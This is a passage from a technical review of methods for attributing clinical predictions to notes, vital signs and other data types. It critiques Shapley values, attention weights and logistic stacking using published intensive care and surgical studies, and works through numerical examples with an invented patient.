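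When one outcome is much more common than the others, always predicting it can account for nearly all of a model's accuracy. In a dataset of video clips, predicting a positive sentiment every time was right in 71.04% of cases, and a model with text and sound reached 80.22%. Text received 11.46 and sound −0.01. The problem would be worse in the standard intensive care task, where predicting that everyone survives is right for 86.8% of stays. AUPRC or log loss would be better to divide than accuracy, and Hu and colleagues point out that their method accepts other measures.

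### From modalities to single features

A clinician who learns that the time series contributed 0.21 will ask which measurements were responsible. One option is to treat every word and measurement as a player and then group the values by modality, as Kamalov describes. The total for each modality can differ from the value it gets when the modalities themselves are the players. Suppose the risk rises by 0.30 only when a patient has all three of low blood pressure, a low blood pH and the word "sepsis" in the notes. If the three features are the players, each gets 0.10, so the time series total 0.20 and the notes 0.10, whereas each modality gets 0.15 if the two modalities are the players.

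Computing exact Shapley values is also infeasible when the players are thousands of features. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a widely used family of methods and a software package, estimates them. One version adds the features one by one in random orders and averages each feature's effect on the output. A 48-hour grid, a note of 512 tokens, and age and sex together have 4,162 features, so one order requires 4,163 predictions and a hundred orders require about 416,000.

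#### Passing values back through successive models

A model with separate encoders lets a researcher divide the work into stages, as van de Beld, Pathak and colleagues (2024) did in *Feature importance to explain multimodal prediction models. A clinical use case*. They predicted death within 30 days of hip fracture surgery for 1,669 patients aged 71 or older, of whom 131 (7.8%) died. The data from before surgery were 76 static features, a hip X-ray and a chest X-ray. The data from during surgery were six series of vital signs and a list of 17 groups of drugs.

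Four encoders reduce the static data, the two X-rays and the vital signs to 16 numbers each. The drugs enter directly as 17 zeros and ones, so the final layers compute the risk from 81 numbers. Van de Beld and colleagues estimated Shapley values for these 81 numbers and added them up by modality. They then used a modified version of the chain rule for derivatives to pass the static data's share back through its encoder to the original 76 features.

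A simplified example shows how credit for a prediction passes back through a model to its inputs. Suppose an encoder computes *h* = 2*a* + *b*, where *a* is 1 if the patient needs help getting out of bed and *b* is 1 if the patient takes a diuretic. The final layers add 10 percentage points of risk for each unit of *h* above 1. A patient with both features has *h* = 3, which adds 20 points. Dividing these points in proportion to each feature's contribution to *h* gives 13.3 to *a*, which supplies two of the three units, and 6.7 to *b*.

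The exact Shapley values for the complete model are 15 and 5, because *b* adds nothing by itself and 10 points when *a* is present. Both divisions add up to 20, but the stage-by-stage one is an approximation because it treats the encoder and the final layers separately.

The modality shares in the hip fracture study need to be read next to the AUROCs of models trained on one modality:

| Modality | AUROC of a model with only this modality | Share of the combined model's attributions |
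|---|---|---|
| Static data | 0.78 | 70.3% |
| Vital signs | 0.49 | 10.4% |
| Chest X-ray | 0.50 | 7.3% |
| Hip X-ray | 0.50 | 7.0% |
| Drugs during surgery | no separate model | 5.0% |

Vital signs and X-rays together received 24.7% of the credit, although none of them alone ranked patients better than chance. They did not help in combination either, since the model with all five modalities had the same AUROC as the model with only static data. The shares may still describe the model faithfully. Van de Beld and colleagues report that models with static data or vital signs overfitted, so the combined model may well respond to patterns in the vital signs that do not recur in new patients. The shares also come from absolute values, so random effects in opposite directions do not cancel.

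The vital signs may have been useless because Van de Beld and colleagues standardised each patient's vital signs using that patient's own mean and spread. A blood pressure that stays dangerously low throughout the operation then looks the same as one that stays normal. The 10.4% is therefore weak evidence about whether blood pressure during surgery matters for survival.

The explanation of each patient's prediction starts from the average prediction in the training set, 36.2%. This is far above the death rate of 7.8% because the training procedure gave each death about 12 times the weight of each survivor. For one patient with a predicted risk of 80.7%, static data contributed 46 percentage points, including 8 for needing help to move from bed to chair. For another, with a predicted risk of 1.2%, static data contributed −31 points, including −9 for having a fracture of the femoral neck. A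 clinician can use these numbers to rank the features, but should not take the 8 points as an increase in the real probability of death.

#### Laying out all modalities as one sequence

Rugolon and colleagues applied SHAP to their intermediate-fusion models for metastasis without dividing the models into stages. SHAP takes a single row of numbers, so they joined the static data, laboratory results, medications and tokens end to end, with ∞ between modalities and −∞ between time points to preserve the record's structure. Every token position and every monthly value is a feature, and a distance measure shows which features are close together. This approach needs no chain rule, but it has far more players than the 81 in the hip fracture model.

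Averaged over patients, the most important modality differed between cancers:

| Cancer | Most important modality | Least important modality |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | Static data | Laboratory results |
| Colon | Text | Laboratory results |
| Lung | Text | Laboratory results |
| Prostate | Medications | Static data |

The SHAP ranking does not match how well each modality predicts alone. In prostate cancer, the model with only medications had an AUPRC of 0.375, lower than those with only laboratory results (0.518) or text (0.593). In breast cancer, the AUPRC was 0.508 with only static data and 0.665 with only text. A hospital deciding which data to collect would be misled if it treated the SHAP ranking as a measure of usefulness. Rugolon and colleagues also found that the most influential individual features varied considerably between patients, which the averages don't show.

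They ran deletion tests, replacing features with their modality's symbol for missing data. They masked features from most to least important, from least to most important, and in random order. Masking the most important features first changed the output sooner for colon, lung and prostate cancer. For breast cancer, the curves for the two opposite orders nearly coincided.

Rugolon and colleagues conclude that the explanations are at least moderately faithful and suggest that in breast cancer the information is spread evenly over many features. But the curves would look the same if the SHAP ranking for breast cancer were mostly noise, so the test does not support the finding that static data matter most there.

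Averaging the output across patients makes the test less sensitive in all four cohorts. Masking important features should lower the output for a patient with a high predicted risk and raise it for one with a low predicted risk. The average output began near 50%, so the data contained patients of both kinds, and their changes partly cancelled out. Separate curves for patients above and below the decision threshold would be easier to interpret.

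### Finding interactions between notes and measurements

Shapley values conceal how modalities work together. Let *t* be 1 if the coma score is low and *n* be 1 if the note contains "unresponsive". Three very different models give both inputs the same values for a patient with *t* = *n* = 1:

| Model | Output with *t* only | Output with *n* only | Output with both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
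|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both: *tn* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Adds them: 0.5*t* + 0.5*n* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Needs either: *t* + *n* − *tn* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

The last column shows the interaction between two kinds of data, which is the model's output with both, minus its output with each alone, plus its output with neither. For the second model of the invented patient's risk, the interaction between time series and notes is 0.46 − 0.40 − 0.34 + 0.10 = −0.18, which is the overlap found earlier.

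Hu and colleagues compute the same quantity for accuracy and call it cooperation. In one of their tasks, the model must compare two sentences to decide whether one follows from the other. Cooperation was 42.52 and accuracy 82.47% with early fusion, compared with 10.55 and 69.77% with late fusion.

#### Projecting a model onto its best additive version

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, ask how much of a model's performance would remain without any interactions. They compute the additive model closest to the original, that is, a sum of one function for each modality. For patient *i* among *N* patients, its output is

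*f̂*(*t*ᵢ, *n*ᵢ) = (1/*N*) Σⱼ *f*(*t*ᵢ, *n*ⱼ) + (1/*N*) Σⱼ *f*(*t*ⱼ, *n*ᵢ) − (1/*N*²) Σⱼₖ *f*(*t*ⱼ, *n*ₖ)

The first term holds the patient's time series fixed and averages the output over all patients' notes, while the second holds the patient's notes fixed and averages over all patients' time series. Both include the overall average, so the third term subtracts it once. Hessel and Lee prove that no additive model has a smaller squared error over all *N*² pairs.

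For *f* = *tn*, with *t* and *n* each equal to 1 in half of the patients, the first term is 0.5*t*, the second is 0.5*n* and the overall average is 0.25. The projection is 0.5*t* + 0.5*n* − 0.25:

| *t* | *n* | Original model | Additive projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

All four of the projection's outputs differ from the original model's by 0.25, which reveals the interaction. But with a threshold of 0.5, the projection classifies every patient as the original model does. A researcher who compares only the two models' accuracy would wrongly conclude that the original contains no interaction. Hessel and Lee observe that additive models can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two yes-or-no inputs. The two exceptions depend on whether the inputs are equal or different.

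Rare combinations are even easier to overlook. If 20% of patients have a low coma score and 10% have "unresponsive" in their notes, the projection becomes 0.1*t* + 0.2*n* − 0.02. A patient with both gets 0.28 instead of 1. The projection still ranks such patients highest, so AUROC may not change. For a clinical model, researchers should also list the patients whose predicted risks change most under the projection. Hessel and Lee allow the projection to be used on single cases but warn that a model's behaviour on one case is hard to interpret.

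The method detects an interaction when the task depends on it. On artificial data in which the answer depended on multiplying the two modalities, the projection lowered a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, near the 50% expected from guessing. On a set of questions about images, designed to require both the question and the image, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5%.

Hessel and Lee then tested seven ordinary tasks with images and text from social media. In six of them, performance was essentially unchanged when they replaced the best interactive model with its additive projection. In the seventh, the F1 score fell by 2.4 points. On one task, classifying the sentiment of tweets, an interactive model was 80.9% accurate, its additive projection 80.7%, and a simple additive model 76.1%. Nearly all of the interactive model's gain over the simple model therefore came from processing each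 modality better, not from interactions between them.

Likewise, with hospital records, intermediate fusion may predict better than late fusion because its encoders trained together, not because it connects notes with measurements. Computing the projection would show which explanation holds for a given model, but it requires *N*² predictions for *N* cases. When that is too many, Hessel and Lee suggest using random samples of 500 cases, each of which requires 250,000 predictions. A model with separate encoders needs to encode each note and each time series only once, so most of these predictions involve just the final layers.

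A harder problem is that most of the pairs are artificial, such as the word "unresponsive" from one patient's notes paired with another patient's coma score of 15. If *t* and *n* were always equal in real patients, the models *tn*, *t* and *n* would make identical predictions for all of them. But the projection would find an interaction in *tn* and none in the other two.

Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues object in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* that existing interaction measures handle only two modalities, require known outcomes and depend on the model's performance. This is only partly true of additive projection, which Hessel and Lee note can be extended to more modalities. Additive projection needs known outcomes only to compare performance, not to compute the new predictions.

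#### Measuring shared information in the data

Unlike additive projection and Shapley values, which examine a model, partial information decomposition can also examine the data before anyone trains a model. It divides the information that two modalities provide about an outcome into four parts: redundancy, which both provide; a unique part for each modality; and synergy, available only from the two together. The unit is the bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses the method to separate what text adds to a time series from what the series already shows.

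In *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) estimated that a task from MIMIC has 0.17 bits of information unique to one modality, none unique to the other, 0.05 bits of redundancy and 0.01 bits of synergy. One modality therefore provides almost all of the information, which agrees with their observation that single-modality models are mostly sufficient for this task. The benchmark pairs time series with tabular data, so the result does not show how much notes and measurements overlap.

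The estimates are also rough. On artificial data with a known redundancy of 0.58 bits, the estimator that Liang and colleagues used for MIMIC returned 0.29. They recommend using the numbers to see which part is largest, not as absolute amounts. Another estimator requires every modality to have a small number of categories, so *When Does Text Inform?* sorts the text into clusters. Two clinical notes that differ only in the word "unresponsive" could easily fall into the same cluster, and the information in that word would be lost.

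"Redundancy" also has a different meaning here, since a positive value does not mean that someone recorded the same fact twice. For *tn* with two independent coin tosses as inputs, the decomposition gives 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. The redundancy is positive because each toss can reveal the same thing about the output, as a 0 in either one rules out an output of 1.

Applying the decomposition to a model's predictions instead of the true outcomes helps to anticipate the effect of missing data. Liang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between a modality's unique information and the drop in performance without it. Removing a modality with very little unique information could still lower performance, and the drop then correlated with synergy (0.73) but not with redundancy (0.01). A hospital could therefore lose a largely redundant source without much harm, provided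 the model does not need it to interpret another source.

### Uncertainty in a modality's share

The difference between a share of 10% for one modality and 7% for another may be due to chance. Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, compute an interval for each modality's Shapley value. They divide the data into two halves and use the first to train a separate model for every combination of modalities. On the second half, they compute how much each modality reduced the prediction error for each person. They then fit two curves that estimate a low and a high percentile of these values from a person's characteristics. For a new patient, the two curves give the ends of the interval.

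These intervals measure something different from the Shapley values of 0.04, 0.21 and 0.15. Each combination of data has its own model, so the intervals describe how useful the data are, not how one installed model uses them. They also depend on an outcome that is still unknown. In the log loss example, the value of the invented patient's notes was 0.64 if she died and −0.21 if she survived, so an interval for her would have to allow for both. Because the trained models stay fixed, the intervals do not show how much the values would change after retraining.

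Chandy and colleagues tested the method on 557 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease. They predicted a score for memory and thinking from scans of two proteins, amyloid and tau, and from the thickness of the brain's cortex on MRI. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from selecting up to two modalities per person, and adding a third helped little or made predictions slightly worse.

They also tested whether each modality matters in particular groups. For women, the p-values were 0.014 for tau and 0.0002 for MRI, but for men both were 1.00. The test checks only for positive contributions, so a p-value of 1.00 means that the estimated contribution was clearly negative, and that tau and MRI made the predictions for men worse. The small p-values are probably too small, because the test treats points on a fitted curve as separate observations and ignores the curve's uncertainty. With 36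 combinations of modality and group, a few low values would also appear by chance.

A simpler check for a model that uses notes and intensive care data is to retrain it several times and report how much the shares vary. Van de Beld and colleagues did this with 25 training runs. The static data's share averaged 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points, so it clearly ranked first. The vital signs' share averaged 10.4%, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points, which is too much variation to rank them above either X-ray.

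## What attention weights show about notes and vital signs

A model with cross-attention computes attention weights for every prediction, so they require no extra runs of the model, unlike Shapley values and integrated gradients. For each hour of measurements, every note gets a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. Researchers often display the weights as a heatmap and treat the darkest cells as marking the notes that mattered.

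### How an hour of measurements attends to notes

Let *m* be the vector for one hour's measurements and *n*ⱼ the vector for note *j*. Cross-attention multiplies them by three matrices that the model learned in training. This gives a query *q* = *W*₁*m* for the hour, and a key *k*ⱼ = *W*₂*n*ⱼ and a value *v*ⱼ = *W*₃*n*ⱼ for each note. The weight of note *j* and the vector *c* that the hour takes from the notes are

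*a*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₗ exp(*q* · *k*ₗ / √*d*)

*c* = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ

where *d* is the number of entries in *q*. What a note contributes depends on its value vector as well as its weight, but a heatmap shows only the weight.

Suppose the invented patient's measurements at hour 46 attend to her notes from hours 5, 27 and 40. The note from hour 27 records only that a nurse repositioned her and updated the family. With *d* = 4, the calculation might be:

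| Note | *q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d* | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 5, admission | 0 | 0.09 | (0.40, −0.20) | (0.04, −0.02) |
| Hour 27, routine care | 2 | 0.67 | (0.05, 0.03) | (0.03, 0.02) |
| Hour 40, "unresponsive" | 1 | 0.24 | (2.00, 1.00) | (0.49, 0.24) |

The routine note gets two thirds of the attention but supplies 6% of the first entry of *c*, while the note containing "unresponsive" supplies 88%.

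Something similar may have happened in *Arbitrary Data as Images* (2025), which shows a mixed-data model's attention for a patient who died in hospital. Attention to the text peaked at the chest X-ray report, although the report contained no findings. The paper interprets the peak as a sign that this part of the text matters when it has content, but a high weight on a value vector close to zero would produce the same peak.

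The attention weights are also never negative, so they cannot show whether a note raised or lowered the risk. At hour 10 the patient has only one note, which gets a weight of 1 whatever it contains. The weights do not show how much the notes matter compared with the measurements, because doubling every entry of *W*₃ would double *c* without changing the attention weights.

### Which notes improve predictions of death

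In 2022, Husmann and colleagues kept a model small so that they could inspect its attention. They used one cross-attention layer with one head, and therefore one set of attention weights, and accepted a slight loss of accuracy. Each hour's measurements formed the query, and the notes supplied the keys and values. They hid each patient's last note because it might mention the death directly.

Adding notes to the measurements raised AUPRC from 0.317 to 0.397 when the model predicted every hour whether a patient would die within the next 24 hours. For predicting death in hospital, AUPRC rose from 0.498 to 0.527. This second gain is smaller when measured against the original benchmark's LSTM, which reached 0.515 with measurements alone.

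To find out which notes helped, Husmann and colleagues added the note types one after another, once from rarest to most common and once in the opposite order:

| Notes added to the measurements | AUPRC, death within 24 hours | AUPRC, death in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| *Rarest first* | | |
| All types rarer than physicians' notes | 0.314 | 0.498 |
| + physicians' notes | 0.314 | 0.495 |
| + radiology reports | 0.325 | 0.514 |
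| + nursing notes | 0.399 | 0.527 |
| *Most common first* | | |
| Nursing notes | 0.392 | 0.525 |
| + radiology reports | 0.395 | 0.526 |
| + physicians' notes | 0.401 | 0.523 |

Husmann and colleagues credit the improvement to nursing notes and radiology reports. For the two predictions of death, the table supports this mainly for nursing notes. Adding radiology reports raised AUPRC by 0.011 and 0.019 when the model had no nursing notes, but by only 0.003 and 0.001 when it did, so most of the useful information in the reports was redundant once the model had nursing notes.

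Physicians' notes brought no clear gain in either order. Husmann and colleagues infer that doctors mostly summarise what the measurements already contain. Another possible reason is that the researchers split notes longer than 128 tokens into pieces and averaged the pieces' vectors. If only one of ten pieces contains a new fact, that piece makes up only a tenth of the average. This puts long notes at a disadvantage, and doctors' notes are often long.

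### Whether the number of notes explains the gain

The most useful types of notes were also the most common. The training data contained 316,015 nursing notes, 183,490 radiology reports and 74,089 physicians' notes. Husmann and colleagues argue that frequency doesn't explain the notes' usefulness, because attention was concentrated on a few notes regardless of type. They illustrate this with heatmaps for two patients.

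Even if these patients are typical, the argument does not work. Suppose every note, whatever its type, has a 5% chance of containing a decisive fact. A patient with 20 nursing notes has a 64% chance of having at least one such note, and a patient with 5 physicians' notes has a 23% chance. The model could concentrate its attention on the one decisive note in both cases, yet nursing notes would help more only because there are more of them.

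The note-type experiment provides better evidence against frequency as the explanation, from a third task in which the model identified which of 25 conditions a patient had. There were 73,227 reports on electrocardiograms (ECGs), about as many as physicians' notes. When note types were added from rarest to most common, ECG reports raised the average AUROC by 0.020 and physicians' notes by 0.006. In the opposite order, the gains were 0.007 and 0.001. The content of the notes therefore mattered for diagnoses, beyond their number. Researchers could settle the question for deaths by retraining the model with equal numbers of nursing and physicians' notes per patient.

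The heatmaps are more useful as descriptions of single cases. One patient's seventh note became available at hour 45, and the model attended to it strongly. The predicted risk then diverged from the prediction of a model without notes. This divergence is better evidence than the heatmap that the note affected the prediction. Deleting the note and rerunning the model would have tested this directly.

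Husmann and colleagues also used attention rollout to look for the important words in such notes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this method, which averages each layer's table of attention weights with a table that leaves every token unchanged, then multiplies the results across layers. Rollout highlighted "dnr" (do not resuscitate) in the first patient's note and "unresponsive" and "tylenol" in the second's. In a later passage about the second patient, it highlighted placeholders for deleted names instead of the decision to give only comfort care.

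The attention inside Clinical BERT highlights these words. Husmann and colleagues did not train Clinical BERT on their prediction tasks, so it would highlight the same words if the rest of the model predicted diagnoses instead of death. The highlighted words therefore show how Clinical BERT represents the note, but they don't explain why the predicted risk rose.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

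Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argue that attention weights should be treated as a faithful explanation only if they agree with other measures of importance and very different weights lead to different predictions. They tested this mainly on bidirectional LSTMs. Two of their tasks, detecting diabetes and distinguishing acute from chronic anaemia, used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III.

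Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree, and is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On the two medical tasks, τ between the attention and gradient rankings of words was 0.38 to 0.47, so the two methods put roughly 70% of word pairs in the same order. When a simpler network encoded each word separately, τ rose to between 0.68 and 0.81. In an LSTM, the vector at the position of "unresponsive" also contains information from the surrounding words, so a high attention weight there may not be due to that word.

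Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights often had little effect on the prediction, and for many documents a search found very different weights that changed it by no more than 0.01. Patients whom the model classified as diabetic were an exception, probably because a few words determine that prediction. Jain and Wallace argue that if two contradictory sets of weights produce the same prediction, neither can be taken to show why the model made it.

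Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the evidence on rankings but object to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each document and bypassed the part of the network that computes them, so a trained model might never produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

They therefore trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. This worked, although the weights differed less from the originals than those found by the document-by-document search. For diabetes, one such model matched the original's F1 score of 0.775 with clearly different weights.

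Wiegreffe and Pinter next tested whether the alternative weights were as useful as the originals. They inserted each set into a simple network that processes every word without its context, and measured F1:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Imitating model with different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 |

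"Attention is not not Explanation" concludes that trained attention weights carry real information about which words matter. The original weights identify words that help to predict the diagnosis, but this does not establish that the LSTM relied on those words for a given patient. The diabetes comparison is also uneven, because the alternative weights came from a more extreme imitating model whose own F1 was only 0.690. In anaemia, the imitating model predicted as well as the original and its weights were just as useful, which favours Jain and Wallace's position.

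Retraining the original model from different random starting points also changed its attention weights considerably for patients without diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter use this to argue that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights are less unusual than they seem. For an auditor, this variation makes a single heatmap less reliable.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention as a source of plausible explanations but caution researchers who want a single faithful explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful scores for words should use attention rather than methods designed to produce them.

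### Evidence from recent clinical models

Tests on clinical data now show that the answer depends on the model. Yeo and colleagues removed the highest-ranked measurements from intensive care records and averaged the change in the prediction, so a higher score means a more faithful ranking:

| Model | Attention | Integrated gradients | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.002 |
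| Same transformer, pretrained | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.003 |
| HyMaTE | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.007 |

HyMaTE and STraTS are two other networks for irregular measurements. Attention was about as faithful as integrated gradients in HyMaTE but far less faithful in STraTS. Pretraining the first transformer cut its attention's faithfulness score by almost two thirds, although the architecture stayed the same. A good result for one model therefore doesn't justify trusting the attention of another.

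Multiplying each attention weight by the output's gradient with respect to that weight can correct for small value vectors. If the invented patient's logit rises by 1 for each unit in either entry of *c*, the routine note gets 0.67 × 0.08, or about 0.05, and the note with "unresponsive" gets 0.24 × 3, or about 0.73. This ranking matches what the notes contribute.

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026), Fan, Wu and colleagues tested a method of this kind on diagnosis codes and laboratory results from MIMIC-IV. The method was more faithful than integrated gradients in four of six combinations of model and task, and about 15 times faster. They did not test unweighted attention, which had scored below gradient methods in X-MMP's deletion tests. They caution that their results may not apply to notes.

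Attention weights can be informative without gradients if the model's design is simple enough. *CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) forecasts patients' next measurements from the latest value and recent trend of each variable, which the model encodes separately. Setting the three largest attention weights to zero raised the squared error about sevenfold for the coma score and more than fourfold for creatinine, a measure of kidney function. Removing the three smallest weights left both errors unchanged.

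Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights are faithful. Their result for the largest weights shows that the forecasts depend on those weights, but their result for the smallest is weak evidence because setting a near-zero weight to zero hardly changes the calculation. Removing three variables at random, or the three that a gradient method ranks highest, would be a harder comparison.

Many papers still interpret attention without such a test. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) lists nursing phrases with high attention, such as "worsening hemodynamic instability" at 0.231. The phrases are plausible, but their weights do not show how much the predictions would change without them. In *Temporal Fusion Nexus*, attention for one kidney transplant patient peaks around episodes of rejection and graft loss.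 The network learned to forecast measurements before anyone used it to predict these outcomes, so the peaks do not explain a predicted risk of graft loss.

*Operation-aware Multimodal Clinical Decision Support System for ICU Discharge Risk Assessment* (2026) interprets attention over 48 hours of vital signs as three clinical phases. Comparing the weights with an even spread changes the picture:

| Hours | Share of attention | Share if every hour counted equally |
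|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 37.9% | 25% |
| 12–36 | 42.3% | 50% |
| 36–48 | 19.7% | 25% |

The middle phase has the largest share of attention only because it is the longest, and its hours get less attention than average. The paper also labels hour 7 "morning clinical review", but hours are counted from the start of the record, so hour 7 can fall at any time of day.

Its removal experiment is more informative. Withholding vital signs changed the predicted risk by 0.101 on average, while withholding notes changed it by 0.0085. Attention weights over the words in those notes would not show this difference, because they add up to 1 however much the notes affect the prediction.

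### When attention is a reasonable first look

Attention weights are most useful for choosing what to test. They suit models with one cross-attention layer and few heads, where each weight belongs to a whole note or a single measured variable. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) points out that the weights in deeper models become more diffuse and harder to trace to particular inputs. Models with separate cross-attention routes in each direction need a heatmap for each route.

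Before interpreting an attention heatmap, a researcher can retrain the model with equal attention weights. If it predicts just as well, the learned weights are not worth interpreting. When Wiegreffe and Pinter did this on a diabetes task, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the learned weights helped. On a news classification task, F1 barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.960.

A heatmap for a single patient should include gradient-weighted scores and the results of deleting the highlighted notes. The invented patient has three notes, so deleting each in turn takes three more predictions. If her predicted risk stays near 0.62 without the routine note from hour 27, the display should not highlight that note, whatever its attention weight. Notes that repeat each other have to be deleted together.

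Researchers need to repeat the same deletions across the test set and in several retrained models before making a claim about all of a hospital's patients, because two heatmaps are not enough evidence.

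## Models built so that each kind of data's contribution can be read

Gradients, Shapley values and attention weights describe a network that has already mixed its modalities. Researchers can instead design a model whose final step adds up a separate term for each modality. The model then computes each modality's contribution as part of the prediction, so researchers don't have to estimate it afterwards. Several clinical models work this way, but some of their terms depend on more than one kind of data.

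### Logistic stacking

Logistic stacking is a form of late fusion in which a logistic regression combines the separate models' predictions. In November 2025, Bakumenko and colleagues used it to join their LSTM for measurements and their transformer for notes on the standard 48-hour mortality task. They turn each predicted risk into a logit, subtract the average logit and divide by the standard deviation. With *z*ₘ and *z*ₙ as the standardised logits for measurements and notes, the combined risk *p* is

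logit(*p*) = *b* + *w*ₘ*z*ₘ + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

The constant *b* and the two weights come from data on 2,435 patients outside the training set. Each modality's contribution is its weight multiplied by its standardised logit. Its share is the absolute value of that contribution divided by the sum of the absolute values of both contributions.

Suppose the constant is −2.4 and the invented patient has these values:

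| Modality | Weight | Standardised logit | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 25% |
| Notes | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 75% |

The logit is 0.6 + 1.8 − 2.4 = 0, which corresponds to a risk of 50%. A clinician can check this sum by hand and see that the notes raised the logit three times as much as the measurements did.

On 2,448 test patients, the combined model had an AUPRC of 0.565, compared with 0.526 for notes alone. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (0.503 to 0.625 and 0.462 to 0.586), but the improvement could still be real, because both models were tested on the same patients and chance affects both AUPRCs in similar ways. An interval for the difference would be more informative, but Bakumenko and colleagues do not report one.

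The learned weights made little difference to how well patients were ranked, since a plain average of the two probabilities had an AUPRC of 0.562. The readable final step did not reduce accuracy in this study, as more flexible final steps did worse, with AUPRCs of 0.535 for a small neural network and 0.490 for a random forest.

#### Reading the contributions and shares

A contribution of zero means that a modality's prediction was average, not that the model ignored it. Suppose the notes model's average logit is −2.5. If it predicts a risk of 7.6% for a patient, her logit is also −2.5, so her notes contribute 0 and have a share of 0%. Different notes would still have changed her risk. The contributions explain why a patient's risk differs from the risk of someone with average logits, which is 8.3% in this example.

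Shares also hide whether the two modalities agree:

| Patient | Measurements | Notes | Shares | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.5 | +1.8 | 45% and 55% | 71% |
| B | −1.5 | +1.8 | 45% and 55% | 11% |

For patient B, the reassuring measurements cancel most of the effect of the notes, but the shares are the same as for patient A. A display should therefore show the signed contributions.

The median share of the notes was about 37%. The notes model ranked patients better on its own than the measurements model did, so the smaller share does not mean that notes are less useful. If a patient's two standardised logits are equally large, the shares depend only on the weights, and a weight 1.7 times as large for the measurements would produce a notes share of 37%. Both models also predicted low risk for most patients, so the median mainly describes how the models reached low predictions.

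#### Patients on whom the models disagree

Bakumenko and colleagues call it a conflict when one model predicts a risk above 50% and the other a risk below it:

| Predictions of the two models | Patients | Observed death rate | Average combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 50% | 78.8% | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| Conflict | 16.1% | 27.9% | 31.1% |
| Both above 50% | 5.1% | 66.9% | 67.4% |

About 41% of all deaths occurred among the conflicting cases, so a clinician has good reason to look at the sources separately for these patients.

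But many of the conflicts probably reflect poor calibration. The notes model gave the higher risk in 360 of them and the measurements model in only 34. According to the calibration results, about 19% of patients die when the notes model predicts 50%, compared with about 42% for the measurements model. If both sources indicate a true risk of 30%, the notes model will predict about 66% and the measurements model about 36%, which counts as a conflict. Bakumenko and colleagues also calibrated both models but counted conflicts using the original predictions. Recounting them with the calibrated predictions would show how often the two sources really differ.

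The conflict label and the contributions also use different reference points, 50% for the label and the average for the contributions. With the average and standard deviation from the example above, a notes prediction of 30% is labelled low but still adds 1.0 to the combined logit because it is well above the average. A clinician who sees "notes: low risk" next to a positive contribution needs to know that both are correct.

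#### From modalities to words

The decomposition is exact only for the final sum. Bakumenko and colleagues use integrated gradients to trace each model's prediction to its inputs, including the transformer that produces the notes' contribution of 1.8. They apply the method to probabilities, but the final step adds logits, so the word attributions do not add up to 1.8.

Explaining the notes model's logit would connect the two levels. The invented patient's notes have a logit of 0.5, which is two standard deviations above the average of −2.5. Each unit of this logit adds 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6 to the combined logit, so the notes contribute 1.8 relative to average notes. If an empty document has a logit of −1.5, the words raise the notes model's logit by 2.0 and the combined logit by 1.2. The remaining 0.6 is the difference between an empty document and average notes, so it can't be attributed to any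 word and needs its own line in the display.

#### When one source is missing

When notes are missing, AUPRC falls to 0.456, partly because of the missing data and partly because of calibration. The system then relies on the measurements model, which scored 0.485 before calibration and 0.456 after. When measurements are missing, it relies on the notes model, which scored 0.526 before calibration and 0.473 after. The calibration method, isotonic regression, assigns the same risk to whole groups of patients, which removes some of the differences in rank between them.

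### A model with ten routes

Stacking leaves no room for interactions between a word and a measurement. Hooman, Larson and Wu (2026), in *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction*, tried to allow such interactions and still keep the contributions readable. Their model combines structured data (mainly hourly measurements), clinical notes and chest X-rays. It computes ten vectors, called routes:

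- Three routes each contain a single modality.
- Six routes each use cross-attention to add information from one modality to another. "Notes informed by X-rays" and "X-rays informed by notes" are separate routes.
- One route combines the six pairs and so contains all three modalities.

Each route *r* has a vector *e*ᵣ and an activation αᵣ between 0 and 1, which is meant to express how strongly the route is present in this patient. For each outcome, the model also computes ten coefficients *R*ᵣ that add up to 1. It predicts the outcome from the vector

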